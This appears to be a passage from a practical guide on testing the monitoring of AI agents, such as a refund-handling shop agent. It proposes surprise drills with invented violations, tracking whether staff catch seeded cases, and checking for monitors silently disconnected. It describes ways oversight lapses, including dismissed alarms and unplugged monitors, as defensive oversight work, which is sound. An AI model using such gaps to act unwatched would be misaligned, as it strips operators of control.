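An alert is useless if nobody reads it. Once a month, without warning, the shop could have a test agent propose a $43 refund on an invented order. Managers would then check whether the enforcer blocked the payment, whether the log contains the verdict, how long the alert took to reach the person on duty, and what that person did. At AISI, the team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes of the alert. An hour's delay is harmless while the supervisor is holding a payment, but much too long if an agent is deleting files.

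The drill should continue until someone makes a decision, because people also dismiss genuine alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

The shop could add a few invented violations to the cases that staff review, then track how many of them staff catch, much as the vendor did with its dangerous commands. Staff should know about this practice but not which cases are invented. If they catch fewer as the queue grows, the shop should first look for the rules that cause the most false alarms.

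Operators also need to run drills in quiet periods. A month without alarms may mean that the agent broke no rules, or that someone disconnected the monitor during an update. Operators can find out which by sending a made-up violation through each tool and checking that the monitor raises an alarm.
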